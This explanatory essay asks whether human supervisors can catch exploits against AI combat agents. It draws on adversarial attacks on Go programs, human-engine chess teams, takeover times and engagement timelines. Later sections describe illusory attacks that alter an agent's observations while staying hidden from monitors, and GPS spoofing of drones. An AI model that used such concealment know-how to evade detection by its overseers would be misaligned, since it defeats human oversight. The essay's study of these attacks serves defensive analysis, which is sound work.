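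Agents in AlphaDogfight could not be exploited through their sensors, because the simulator gave every agent exact data on both aircraft. Real aircraft lack such data. In the X-62A's intercepts of April 2026, the agent relied on an infrared pod to find its target. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies that target as a T-38 training jet. DARPA's next goal is combat beyond visual range, where a pilot in the cockpit also depends on sensors and cannot check them by looking out of the window.

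An enemy could also combine the two kinds. In the dive imagined earlier, one pilot could fake a loss of speed while jamming hid the second fighter. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that researchers have not fully explored such combinations.

### The attacker's position in Go and in war

KataGo's attackers could download the program they wanted to beat. To study a combat agent, an enemy would have to capture a drone with its software intact, steal the software some other way, or build an imitation by observing how the agent behaves. Armed forces can make all of this difficult with encryption and secrecy. They lose some of that protection if they build the agent on an openly published model, which the enemy can also study. But an attacker needs a copy only to find an exploit. Pelrine carried out the cyclic attack without a computer's help, and a pilot might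 likewise learn a trick that a program had found by studying the software from a single captured drone.

A copy also lets an enemy practice quickly and safely in simulation. Falco trained on billions of simulated dogfights in about five weeks, and the F-16 flight model in the trials was open-source software. Without a copy, an enemy has to experiment in real encounters, where it can lose an aircraft and its pilot if an attempt fails. The Marines found their tricks within a day, but they could experiment without being shot at.

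Exploits found in a simulator may fail in real flight. Pope and colleagues noticed that their agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. Rounding differences of around one millionth built up, 50 times per simulated second, until the aircraft were in different places. The researchers dealt with this by cutting off the later decimals. In real combat, wind and sensor noise cause much larger differences, so an exploit that relies on an exact sequence of replies would probably fail. But the cyclic attack on Go programs does not depend on exact positions, and an exploit against a combat agent that tolerated as much variation could still work outside the simulator.

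Physics restricts the attacker as well. A Go player can place a stone on almost any empty point and loses only points by sacrificing stones, while an aircraft used as bait may be shot down. A learned policy, the part of an agent that training shapes, also may not control everything the agent does. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), the policy handles only the engagement, and hand-written rules handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. A trick that would make the agent fly into another aircraft might fail against such rules, unless the enemy had studied them too.

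Hidden information helps both sides. The attacker may not know whether software or a person is flying the aircraft ahead, or whether a lure has worked on the agent. But the attacker can also keep a second fighter out of sight, which is impossible in Go because both players see the whole board.

The attacker's biggest advantage in war is that identical units share their flaws, as Scharre pointed out, so one discovery can be used many times. In one of the setups in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, both friendly aircraft use the same policy and receive a shared picture of the whole scene, so false data in that picture would reach both at once. A fleet with several different agents would be less exposed. How often an exploit must work to be worth using depends on what the attacker loses when it fails. A trick that succeeds in a quarter of fights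 would be worth using with cheap drones against an agent that otherwise almost always wins, but not with a pilot who would die in the other three quarters.

Defenders have better access to their own systems than any enemy does, and could search for exploits first. But Bastian says there is no well-developed capability for testing fielded AI systems for such vulnerabilities. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, SABER's plan includes four exercises over nine months and repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. Even a thorough programme can try only some of the possible attacks. RAND, a think tank, studied attacks on military AI and found that the outcome depends on both the defender's design and the attacker's choices, but it explored only a few of the possible combinations.

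## Does adding a human make a superhuman game engine stronger?

Testing will not find every exploit before an enemy does, so some would be left for a supervisor to catch. Sceptics doubt that a person can help a machine that plays much better. Chess is a good test because people have teamed up with engines (chess programs) since 1998. In that time, engines went from narrowly beating the world champion to being far stronger than any human.

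### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced advanced chess, in which a player consults engines during the game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, explains that the engine would calculate tactics and check for blunders, while the person would supply strategy and suggest moves worth considering.

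Freestyle chess went further and let people use any engines and helpers they liked. Eight large online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 accepted people, engines and "centaurs" (human-engine teams). Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) note in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently finished first, although engines were already superhuman. Two American amateurs won in 2005, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

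A centaur's tournament win is weak evidence of how well the typical centaur team plays. If most of the entrants were centaurs, one of them would probably have won anyway.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, each at least 100 moves long. He measured move quality with a newer engine, Stockfish 4. When he ranked the performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100.

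But when Regan ranked teams and engines by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse. He traced this to one series of long matches between engines, which had produced smaller errors than other computer events. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus extra seconds for each move. The engines' advantage may therefore be partly due to their extra time, and on balance the data support the view that good teams were at least as strong as engines alone.

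Because the analysis used Stockfish as the judge, it would have counted a person's move as a mistake if that move had rescued the team from a blind spot that Stockfish shared.

### When people stopped helping

Tyler Cowen used Regan's data to argue that a person with an engine was stronger than the engine alone. In 2013 he also reported, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, a debate among computer chess enthusiasts about whether this was still true. Some thought that people no longer added anything at 90 minutes per game, but still did at a day per move. Around 2008, the best teams had been better than engines even at 90 minutes. These were forum opinions, not measurements, but they came from people who followed such games closely.

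Cowen listed four ways a person could help: point the engine's search towards promising moves, tell it when to spend more time, notice where several engines disagreed and have them look deeper, or set a trap for an opposing engine whose stored opening moves they knew. He expected comparing engines to stay useful longest, although it would become harder to find serious disagreements and to know which engine to trust.

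Comparing engines is also the method that would transfer best to supervision, because the person does not have to outplay the machine. A supervisor could run a second, differently trained combat agent alongside the first and look closely whenever their choices differed. This would help only if the second agent did not have the same blind spot.

If people can still improve on chess engines anywhere, it should be in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may legally use engines. Edwards wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) just after winning the game's 32nd world championship. He won the final with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Strong correspondence tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

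Two of Edwards's own games illustrate the change. In the earlier one, engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to an ending in which the defender could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards saw this, found a different move and won. In the world championship final, he still planned further ahead than the engines, spending dozens of moves manoeuvring to provoke a single pawn advance. He believed he could force the next one too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules. He tried something else and the game was drawn.

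Close finishes have continued since then, even in events where the starting position varies. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* records a seven-player correspondence event that ran from August 2022 to June 2026 and needed an additional tie-break.

Each side in these games has a person and a very strong engine. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, the result doesn't show what the person and the engine each contributed, so the many draws don't prove that people add nothing. They do show that whatever a person adds is rarely enough to beat an opponent with the same equipment.

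### Which human skills matter

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) follows 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. They played alone in ordinary tournaments and with engines in centaur tournaments. In engine tournaments, the engines played by themselves after people had chosen and tuned them.

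In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, where people play with the help of an engine, the player's chess rating made almost no difference. Engine strength had no detectable effect either, presumably because everyone could get a very good engine. But a record in earlier centaur games that was one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points.

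The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 tournament winners. Ten had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating. Those six averaged 1,994, just below the US Chess Federation's expert level.

Krakowski and colleagues did not compare teams with engines playing alone, so their study cannot show that people made the engines stronger. It does suggest that the best supervisor for a machine may be someone who knows the machine well, not necessarily the person who is best at the task. For a dogfighting agent, that might be an engineer who has watched thousands of its simulated fights rather than an experienced pilot.

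### A simulated human and an engine

Shoresh and Loewenstein separated a centaur player's two jobs, suggesting moves and deciding whose suggestion to follow. They replaced the human player with Maia, a program trained only on human games, which plays like a strong amateur rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead.

When Maia and Leela agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, and its score was the share of games won plus half the share drawn. In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong. Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35, and choosing between their moves at random gave a score in between.

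Shoresh and Loewenstein then tried three better managers:

- The expert was a stronger version of Stockfish, which rated the two moves and picked the one it preferred.
- The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess and never saw the suggested moves. It saw only the board, and learned from the results of games which partner to trust in which positions.
- The oracle played out the rest of the game after each of the two moves, using an exact model of the opponent, and picked the move that led to the better result.

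They repeated the experiment with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents, while Maia stayed the same. In the table, a gain means the team scored better than its stronger member did alone.

| Manager | Leela about as strong as Maia | Leela somewhat stronger | Leela much stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.50 | Gain | No gain |
| Trained manager | 0.54 | Smaller gain | No gain |
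| Oracle | 0.80 | Gain | Gain |

The expert's result is surprising because, at its strongest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself. Making it stronger hardly improved the team. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the expert evaluating each move as if it would also play the moves that followed. A brilliant move doesn't help if the weaker players can't follow it up well. The trained manager had much less knowledge of chess than the expert but more knowledge of the two players.

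The oracle's score of 0.80 shows how much the team could gain in principle, but it probably overstates what the human-like partner contributed. Anyone who can try two moves and keep the better one will do well, even if neither partner has special insight. The oracle uses information that no supervisor could have, as does the all-knowing observer Tseng and colleagues imagined for Go.

These experiments involved no real people. Besides choosing between two moves, real centaur players could question the engines, compare several of them and look further ahead. The results therefore don't set a limit on what human teams can do. They are more useful for explaining why a person who sometimes has the better move may still fail to improve the team.

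### Why the decisive moments are hard to find

The oracle seldom chose the weaker partner's move, yet its team did far better than the others. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner could contribute only a few important decisions. A manager has to find these among many disagreements in which the stronger partner is right or the choice hardly matters.

Suppose the partners disagree 100 times and the weaker one has a significantly better move in two of those cases. A manager that classifies 90 percent of cases correctly would usually find both. But it would also wrongly give the weaker partner about ten of the other 98 decisions, or roughly five bad choices for every good one. These numbers are made up, but the problem gets worse as the engine improves, because the exceptions become rarer.

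Rare exceptions are also hard to learn. A manager that always follows the engine will be right nearly every time, so it has little reason from experience to do anything else. In chess, the result comes many moves after the decision, so it is hard to tell which choice caused it.

No simple feature of the board identified the positions where the trained manager chose Maia. The researchers compared 15 features, such as the number of pieces, the pawn structure and the king's freedom to move, and each differed only slightly between positions where the manager chose Maia and those where it chose Leela. A manager trained to only add up these features with fixed weights chose the same partner every time. A neural network that combined them in more complicated ways improved the team's result to 0.47, but nobody could turn that into a rule of thumb for a human supervisor.

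### Assistance and synergy

People sometimes defend human-machine teams by pointing out that the person does better with the machine's help. This is true in many fields, but it doesn't answer the sceptics. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish the two claims by comparing the performance *P* of a human (*H*), a machine (*A*) and the team (*H + A*):

- Assistance, which they call augmentation, is *P(H + A) − P(H)*.
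- Synergy is *P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}*.

A human-engine team has positive synergy only if it plays better than both the human and the engine do alone. Of the 84 groups of chess studies in Ciancarini and Pareschi's review, only seven evaluated synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that when a machine is much better than a person at some decision, the person has few chances to improve the machine's choice and many to make it worse. But they think people may remain useful for setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

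Much more evidence comes from outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

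The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Assistance | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
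| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but the people improved on it only in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly affect synergy.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual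 figures may contain errors. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

These averages count against having a human in the loop reconsider every decision of a superior machine. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. A supervisor on the loop who left nearly all decisions alone would have fewer chances to do damage, so the loss of 0.54 probably overstates the harm in that role.

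### Human-machine teams in Go

The best-known team games in Go took place in May 2017 in Wuzhen, China, and involved Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. In the pair game, Lian Xiao and AlphaGo beat Gu Li and AlphaGo, with the partners on each side taking turns to move. In the team game, five Chinese professionals played together against AlphaGo, consulting one another, and lost.

Neither game shows whether a person made AlphaGo stronger. In one, both sides paired a professional with AlphaGo, and in the other, the five professionals had no program to help them. Taking turns is also very different from supervising, because each person in a pair had to make half of their side's moves whether or not they had anything to add. To find out whether a person helps, the organisers would have had to arrange many games between a pair and AlphaGo alone.

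Professionals have meanwhile learned a lot from Go programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depended on one another. This interdependence began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has remained high, which brings professional play closer to that of the engines.

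A supervisor who has trained with a program may find its plans easier to follow, but may also have learned to trust its mistaken judgements. Cerioli and colleagues didn't test for either effect.

### Centaurs in military planning

Like Scharre, Black and Darken (2024) of the Naval Postgraduate School take human-computer chess teams as a model for the armed forces. In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, they want to build AI agents that help commanders and planners by playing out possible courses of action. Following Kasparov, they argue that human intuition and machine calculation together often produced stronger chess than top grandmasters or computers alone. They also cite his observation that people moved from supplying strategy to "quality control" as engines improved.

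Kasparov's account dates from 2017, before the neural-network engines that Edwards blames for the scarcity of wins in correspondence chess. Even so, the comparison may now apply better to planning than to chess. Planners often have hours or days, and Black and Darken note that learning agents still struggle with large and complex battle simulations. If people are better planners than the AI, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected give some reason to expect a gain from combining the two.

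By contrast, a person watching a dogfighting agent is probably a worse pilot than the agent and has far less time than a player in a freestyle game. Someone can therefore accept the centaur as a model for planning staffs but reject it as a model for supervising combat agents.

### Average strength and rescue from an exploit

The sceptics are largely right that letting a person choose some of a much stronger machine's moves usually won't improve its average performance, and may worsen it. But a supervisor could still help against an exploit. A tournament score is an average over the opponents who take part, so it can hide a weakness as serious as KataGo's.

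Successful rescues might not show up in tournament scores. If an opponent exploited a blind spot in one game out of a hundred and a supervisor saved every such game, the team's score would rise by at most one percentage point. Chance alone could easily move the score by that much over 1,000 games, the number that Shoresh and Loewenstein played with each team.

Some chess opponents looked for weaknesses. Cowen's fourth way of helping was to trap a particular engine, and Krakowski and colleagues report that players tuned their engines to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's engine. People may therefore have won some games by finding the other engine's blind spots and saved others by avoiding their own engine's, but the results do not separate these games from the rest. In the reported examples, people were also helping the attacker, often with time to prepare.

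Chess engines also have blind spots that people can see. Shoresh and Loewenstein point to collections of unusual problems that are difficult for superhuman programs but that people can solve by reasoning. Edwards's blockade was a similar problem for the engines of its time. Such positions have little effect on an engine's average score if they seldom arise, but they would matter much more against an opponent who could bring them about at will.

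During an exploit, an ordinary person may briefly be the better player. The gain found in teams with a stronger human may not apply here, though, because those people were better at the task in general, which probably helped them judge when to trust themselves. A supervisor of a superhuman machine is better only in a few situations, and has learned from all the others to defer to it. The managers in Shoresh and Loewenstein's unequal teams failed because they had the same difficulty judging when to trust themselves.

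However, an exploit can make the decisive moments easier to find. An attacker with a reliable trick will want to use it again, so there will be more moments when the supervisor should step in. These moments may also resemble one another, as they do in the cyclic attack. In chess, no single feature of the board identified the positions in which Maia should take over.

The supervisor would need to know about the exploit beforehand. Otherwise, they would be in about as poor a position to help as the managers who could not improve a much stronger engine.

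## Can a supervisor act before the damage is done?

A supervisor who recognises an exploit still has to stop it in time, and sceptics say that combat is too fast for this. Their objection amounts to an inequality. An override works only if

*W* ≥ *N* + *D* + *T* + *R*

where *W* is the intervention window and the other letters are the times that the parts of an override take:

- *N* is the time to notice, from the first visible sign of the exploit until the supervisor realises that something is wrong.
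- *D* is the time to decide whether to override and what to do instead.
- *T* is the time to transmit the command to the agent.
- *R* is the time to regain control, until a person or a backup program is flying the aircraft properly.

The aircraft then needs time to escape, but *W* already allows for that, because the window closes when it is too late to begin escaping.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four parts take 6, 3, 1 and 4 seconds, for a total of 14. If an enemy's lure develops over 20 seconds and is visible from the start, the supervisor can stop it with six seconds to spare. If the lure takes 5 seconds, the supervisor regains control nine seconds too late. An alarm that cut the time to notice from 6 seconds to zero would not prevent the damage in the 5-second case, because the other three parts take 8 seconds.

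The six spare seconds may also not be enough. A supervisor who took 13 seconds to notice the longer lure, instead of the usual 6, would fail to stop it. The important measure is therefore how often the total time exceeds the window, which the average may not show.

The enemy also has some influence over how much time the supervisor has to act. An engineer who finds that drivers need more time to take over from a self-driving car can make the car warn them earlier. An enemy who learned that supervisors need 14 seconds would look for lures that work in less, and could train an adversarial policy to use them. Physics limits how fast a lure can work, since an aircraft can only slow down or turn so quickly, and the agent needs time to respond to the lure.

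### How long people take to regain control

The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars.

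Much of this range reflects what the drivers had to do. In one experiment they only had to brake for a bright red stop sign, which took 0.87 seconds. The mean of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had no reason to hurry. But takeover times also vary a lot between people in the same situation, and Liang and colleagues warn that a minority of drivers need much longer than average.

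Even the average understates how long a supervisor of a combat agent would need. These studies measure the time from a takeover request or the start of a critical event to the driver's first deliberate use of the pedals or steering wheel. An exploited agent may never send a request, because it has not detected a problem. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts shorten takeover time by about 65 percent. If so, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds with an alert would take nearly 8 without one.

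People can also touch the controls before they understand the situation. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated videos of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each video, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own. They stopped getting better at placing the cars at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20. This is discouraging for dogfights, which depend heavily on relative speed, especially since these participants were paying attention from the first frame.

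Results from real roads are similar. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers in which a car was closing on the one ahead. They calculated how soon the cars would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover. The danger can therefore keep growing for a while after a person has control, although the drivers didn't necessarily make it worse, since they tend to take over when a gap is already shrinking.

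Military supervisors would be better trained than these drivers, and Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. But a supervisor has to follow an opponent who moves in three dimensions and is trying to mislead. The invented total of 14 seconds is therefore not especially pessimistic for an exploit that triggers no alarm.

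### Safety pilots aboard the X-62A

The safety pilots on the X-62A flights were in almost the best possible position to supervise, because they sat in the aircraft. They did not use their switch in the dogfights or in other tests. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the two pilots in the cockpit, who also switched between agents to compare them, never had to take over. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while agents manoeuvred against a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the flight controls.

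A safety pilot in the cockpit can transmit a command with almost no delay and can feel what the aircraft is doing. But nobody had to take over, so the flights did not measure how long an override takes.

The close passes left a safety pilot little time to react. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the aircraft came within half a mile of each other, and at their reported speed, half a mile takes 1.5 seconds to cover.

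Researchers could measure override times on such flights by programming the agent to make a mistake at a safe distance from other aircraft, without telling the safety pilot when. They could then repeat the test with a supervisor on the ground watching several aircraft.

### Engagement timelines

Published timelines for weapons are rough, and they measure different things. The table's entries for vehicle defences, C-RAM and the American naval air-defence system Aegis come from *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The entry for the Patriot missile system comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the loss of a Tornado jet in 2003. The entry for a ship's close-in gun is a calculation with round numbers.

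| Engagement | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle defences such as Trophy | Milliseconds | Defeating an incoming rocket or missile |
| C-RAM | Seconds | Radar detection to interception |
| Aegis | Seconds | Detection to engagement |
| Close-in ship gun | 5 seconds | A missile at 300 metres per second crossing the last 1,500 metres |
| Patriot, Tornado shootdown | About one minute | The crew's decision whether to fire |
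| F-15E over Kosovo | 9 seconds | Clearer camera picture to the officer's decision to divert the weapon |
| X-62A close pass | 1.5 seconds | Half a mile at 1,200 miles per hour |
| AlphaDogfight | Under two minutes | A whole fight |

Drone strikes have no typical timeline. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It may search for a long time and then dive within seconds.

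Sources disagree about how much time passed between the Tornado's detection and the impact. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it at less than ten seconds and uses the case to show how quickly human control becomes meaningless. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, which implies a longer interval. Its figure is more credible because the inquiry had the jet's data recorder and American witness statements.

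The Ministry of Defence also concluded that if the crew had waited, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting can therefore help even if nobody uses the time to think, because the situation becomes clearer. But the crew believed an anti-radar missile was coming straight at them, and a real one might have hit them while they waited.

### Why total engagement speed is the wrong measure

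A supervisor may have time to stop an exploit, even in a fast engagement, because an exploit may take much longer to set up than to finish. Sceptics often treat the speed of an engagement as decisive. Scharre makes a version of their argument about self-driving cars. If a car is moving at highway speed in dense traffic, he writes, the ability to grab the wheel is merely "the illusion of control", particularly for an inattentive driver. This is a good argument about sudden failures, but it may not apply to an exploit that is slow to set up.

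In the imagined dive, the enemy might spend 20 seconds luring the agent down and one second firing. The supervisor has most of those 20 seconds to act if some sign of the lure is visible. Similarly, the ship gun's 5 seconds cover only the end of the missile's approach. If the ship's radar detects the missile 20 kilometres away, the crew has more than a minute before impact.

The total length of an engagement can also make an override look easier than it is. A dogfight may last two minutes, but the feint that decides it may take only five seconds. And a supervisor can run out of time to intervene well before the loss is visible, as in the Go game with the larger ring.

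Some losses are also reversible, or happen one at a time. If an enemy lures an agent away from the base it is guarding, a supervisor can undo the error by sending it back, unless the enemy has already attacked. A supervisor may still be able to act even after a weapon is fired. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*), so they can change their minds until shortly before it hits.

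A supervisor who acts too late to prevent the first loss may still prevent later ones. Suppose that decoys trick an agent into firing its eight missiles at ten-second intervals, and that the first sign of trouble is the first launch. A supervisor who needs 14 seconds to stop the agent loses two missiles and saves six. If the agent had fired all eight at once, the supervisor would have saved none unless the missiles could be recalled.

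An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that rules for human review should distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions. For exploits, this would mean checking the inequality separately for each possible loss, because a supervisor may act in time to save the ammunition but not the aircraft.

### What happens if the supervisor does nothing

The inequality applies most directly to a supervisor on the loop, who must intervene to stop an exploit. A supervisor in the loop can prevent an action by withholding approval. Patriot supports both arrangements: in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

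When the supervisor is in the loop, delay prevents good shots rather than allowing bad ones, as it does on the loop. Suppose the agent has 4 seconds to shoot down an enemy aircraft. With the invented numbers from before, the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice the request, approve it and transmit the answer, so the agent misses its chance. An enemy could exploit this delay by never staying in view for long.

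Waiting for approval would also be hopeless in some situations. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and is generally critical of its automatic mode, accepts that defending against ballistic missiles is too complex and fast for a person in the loop. He thinks a large salvo could overwhelm even operators who only supervise the system, if they supervise it too closely.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) recommend "management by consent", in which a person approves actions, over "management by exception", in which the person steps in only when something seems wrong. They expect that having to approve actions will keep operators engaged and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. They exempt cases with almost no time to respond.

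A dogfighting agent would probably combine the two arrangements. It might need approval to fire, but nobody could approve each of the many small flight adjustments it makes every second. If the supervisor did nothing, the agent would hold its fire but keep diving into the trap.

To cover the dive as well, the agent could ask for approval before larger manoeuvres, such as following an opponent below a certain altitude, and climb away if it received no answer. The supervisor would then have a clear moment to consider whether the opponent was setting a trap. However, some damaged enemies would escape, and an enemy who learned the altitude could take refuge below it.

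### A five-second floor

*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress. The proposal excludes defences against incoming rockets and shells, where any delay could be fatal.

The group argues that this would not be a radical change, because even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a window "in the low single-digit seconds". It gives no measurements of these windows, and it also says that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation. By its own figures, then, some of these windows are too short to be useful. A supervisor already watching the right target might be able to act in four seconds, but one who first had to work out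 what was happening would not.

The evidence for five seconds is also weak. The group takes its range of three to seven seconds from the experiment by Lu and colleagues, but people in that experiment needed 7 to 12 seconds to grasp where the cars were and longer to judge their speeds. In a small pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and three was the minimum. Five seconds therefore looks more like a political compromise than a time in which most people could make a good decision. The group calls five seconds a floor, which the armed forces could raise, and says training and well-designed displays are also necessary.

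The main objection is that a force made to delay at all will lose fights to faster enemies. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed. The Cipher Brief's contributor adds that if the human reviewer approves whatever the machine recommends, the delay is a disadvantage with no benefit.

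How much the delay matters depends on the target. Five seconds would rarely matter in a strike on a parked vehicle. In a dogfight, two aircraft approaching each other at 1,200 miles per hour would cover 1.7 miles in that time, and the chance to fire would often be gone. The objection is therefore right about dogfights, but it doesn't rule out every delay. The agent can also keep tracking the target and manoeuvring while the person decides, which makes the delay less harmful.

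The floor's more basic limitation as a hedge against exploits is that it delays the agent's shot. If an enemy has lured the agent into a losing position and is about to shoot it, the floor would give the enemy five more seconds to fire first. The floor would help more against decoys and disguised targets, where firing is the mistake and a closer look might reveal it. The law would also have to specify that the weapon holds its fire if nobody answers. If it fired automatically after five seconds, the supervisor would only be on the loop, with five seconds to stop the shot.

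## Can a supervisor recognise an exploit that is built to look normal?

Extra seconds help only if the supervisor can see that something is wrong, and sceptics doubt that a supervisor could, even in a slow fight. In the imagined dive, a supervisor with a perfect view could watch the whole lure and find nothing to object to until the second fighter appeared. A supervisor on the ground relies on displays, and the enemy may also have falsified what they show.

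The Go games are a poor guide to how subtle an exploit can be, because nobody trained those adversaries to hide their strategy. Their openings looked like a beginner's. An enemy who knew people were watching would have reason to prefer an exploit that resembled ordinary fighting, even if it worked less often.

### The price of staying hidden

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, worked out what perfect concealment would require of an attacker who alters an agent's observations. Let *P* be the probability distribution over everything the agent observes and does in normal operation, and *Q* the same distribution under attack. They call an attack ε-illusory if

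*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) ≤ ε

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples reveal which of two distributions they came from. If ε is zero, the distributions are identical and no test on the agent's data can do better than guessing.

In their simplest example, the agent starts in situation A one time in three and in situation B two times in three, and has to choose an action that suits the situation. An attacker who always reports the wrong one deceives the agent every time, but A then appears in two-thirds of the reports instead of one-third, which anyone keeping count would eventually notice. To stay hidden, the attacker lies every time the situation is A but only half the time it is B. A then appears in the usual one-third of reports, and the attacker still deceives the agent in two-thirds of cases.

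Concealment therefore puts the attacker at some disadvantage, but perhaps not enough to matter in a war. A supervisor who sees only the reports the agent receives is no better at detecting the exploit than a statistical test, but one who can see the actual situation would spot each false report at once. In a small study, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that people had more trouble detecting illusory attacks than ordinary ones.

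### Drones that report the wrong position

Mary Cummings, Miroslav Pajic and their colleagues tested whether a drone's video helps people detect false GPS signals, which can make the drone drift off its route while still reporting that it is on course. In the simulator they built at Duke University, one person supervises several drones. The map shows each drone's reported position, and the video shows the ground at its true position. An operator who compares the two can therefore find the discrepancy however convincing the false signal is.

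Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, had 36 people carry out two missions each, one with a high workload and one with a low workload. At random moments, the simulator asked the operator to check a drone. The operator opened the video and reported whether the position on the map was correct. The participants made 641 such checks, and the researchers identified three main ways of comparing the video with the map:

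| Feature compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

About 17 percent of all the checks were wrong, counting both missed attacks and false alarms. The advantage of road patterns may be due to chance, because Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, found no significant difference in correct detection between operators' strategies.

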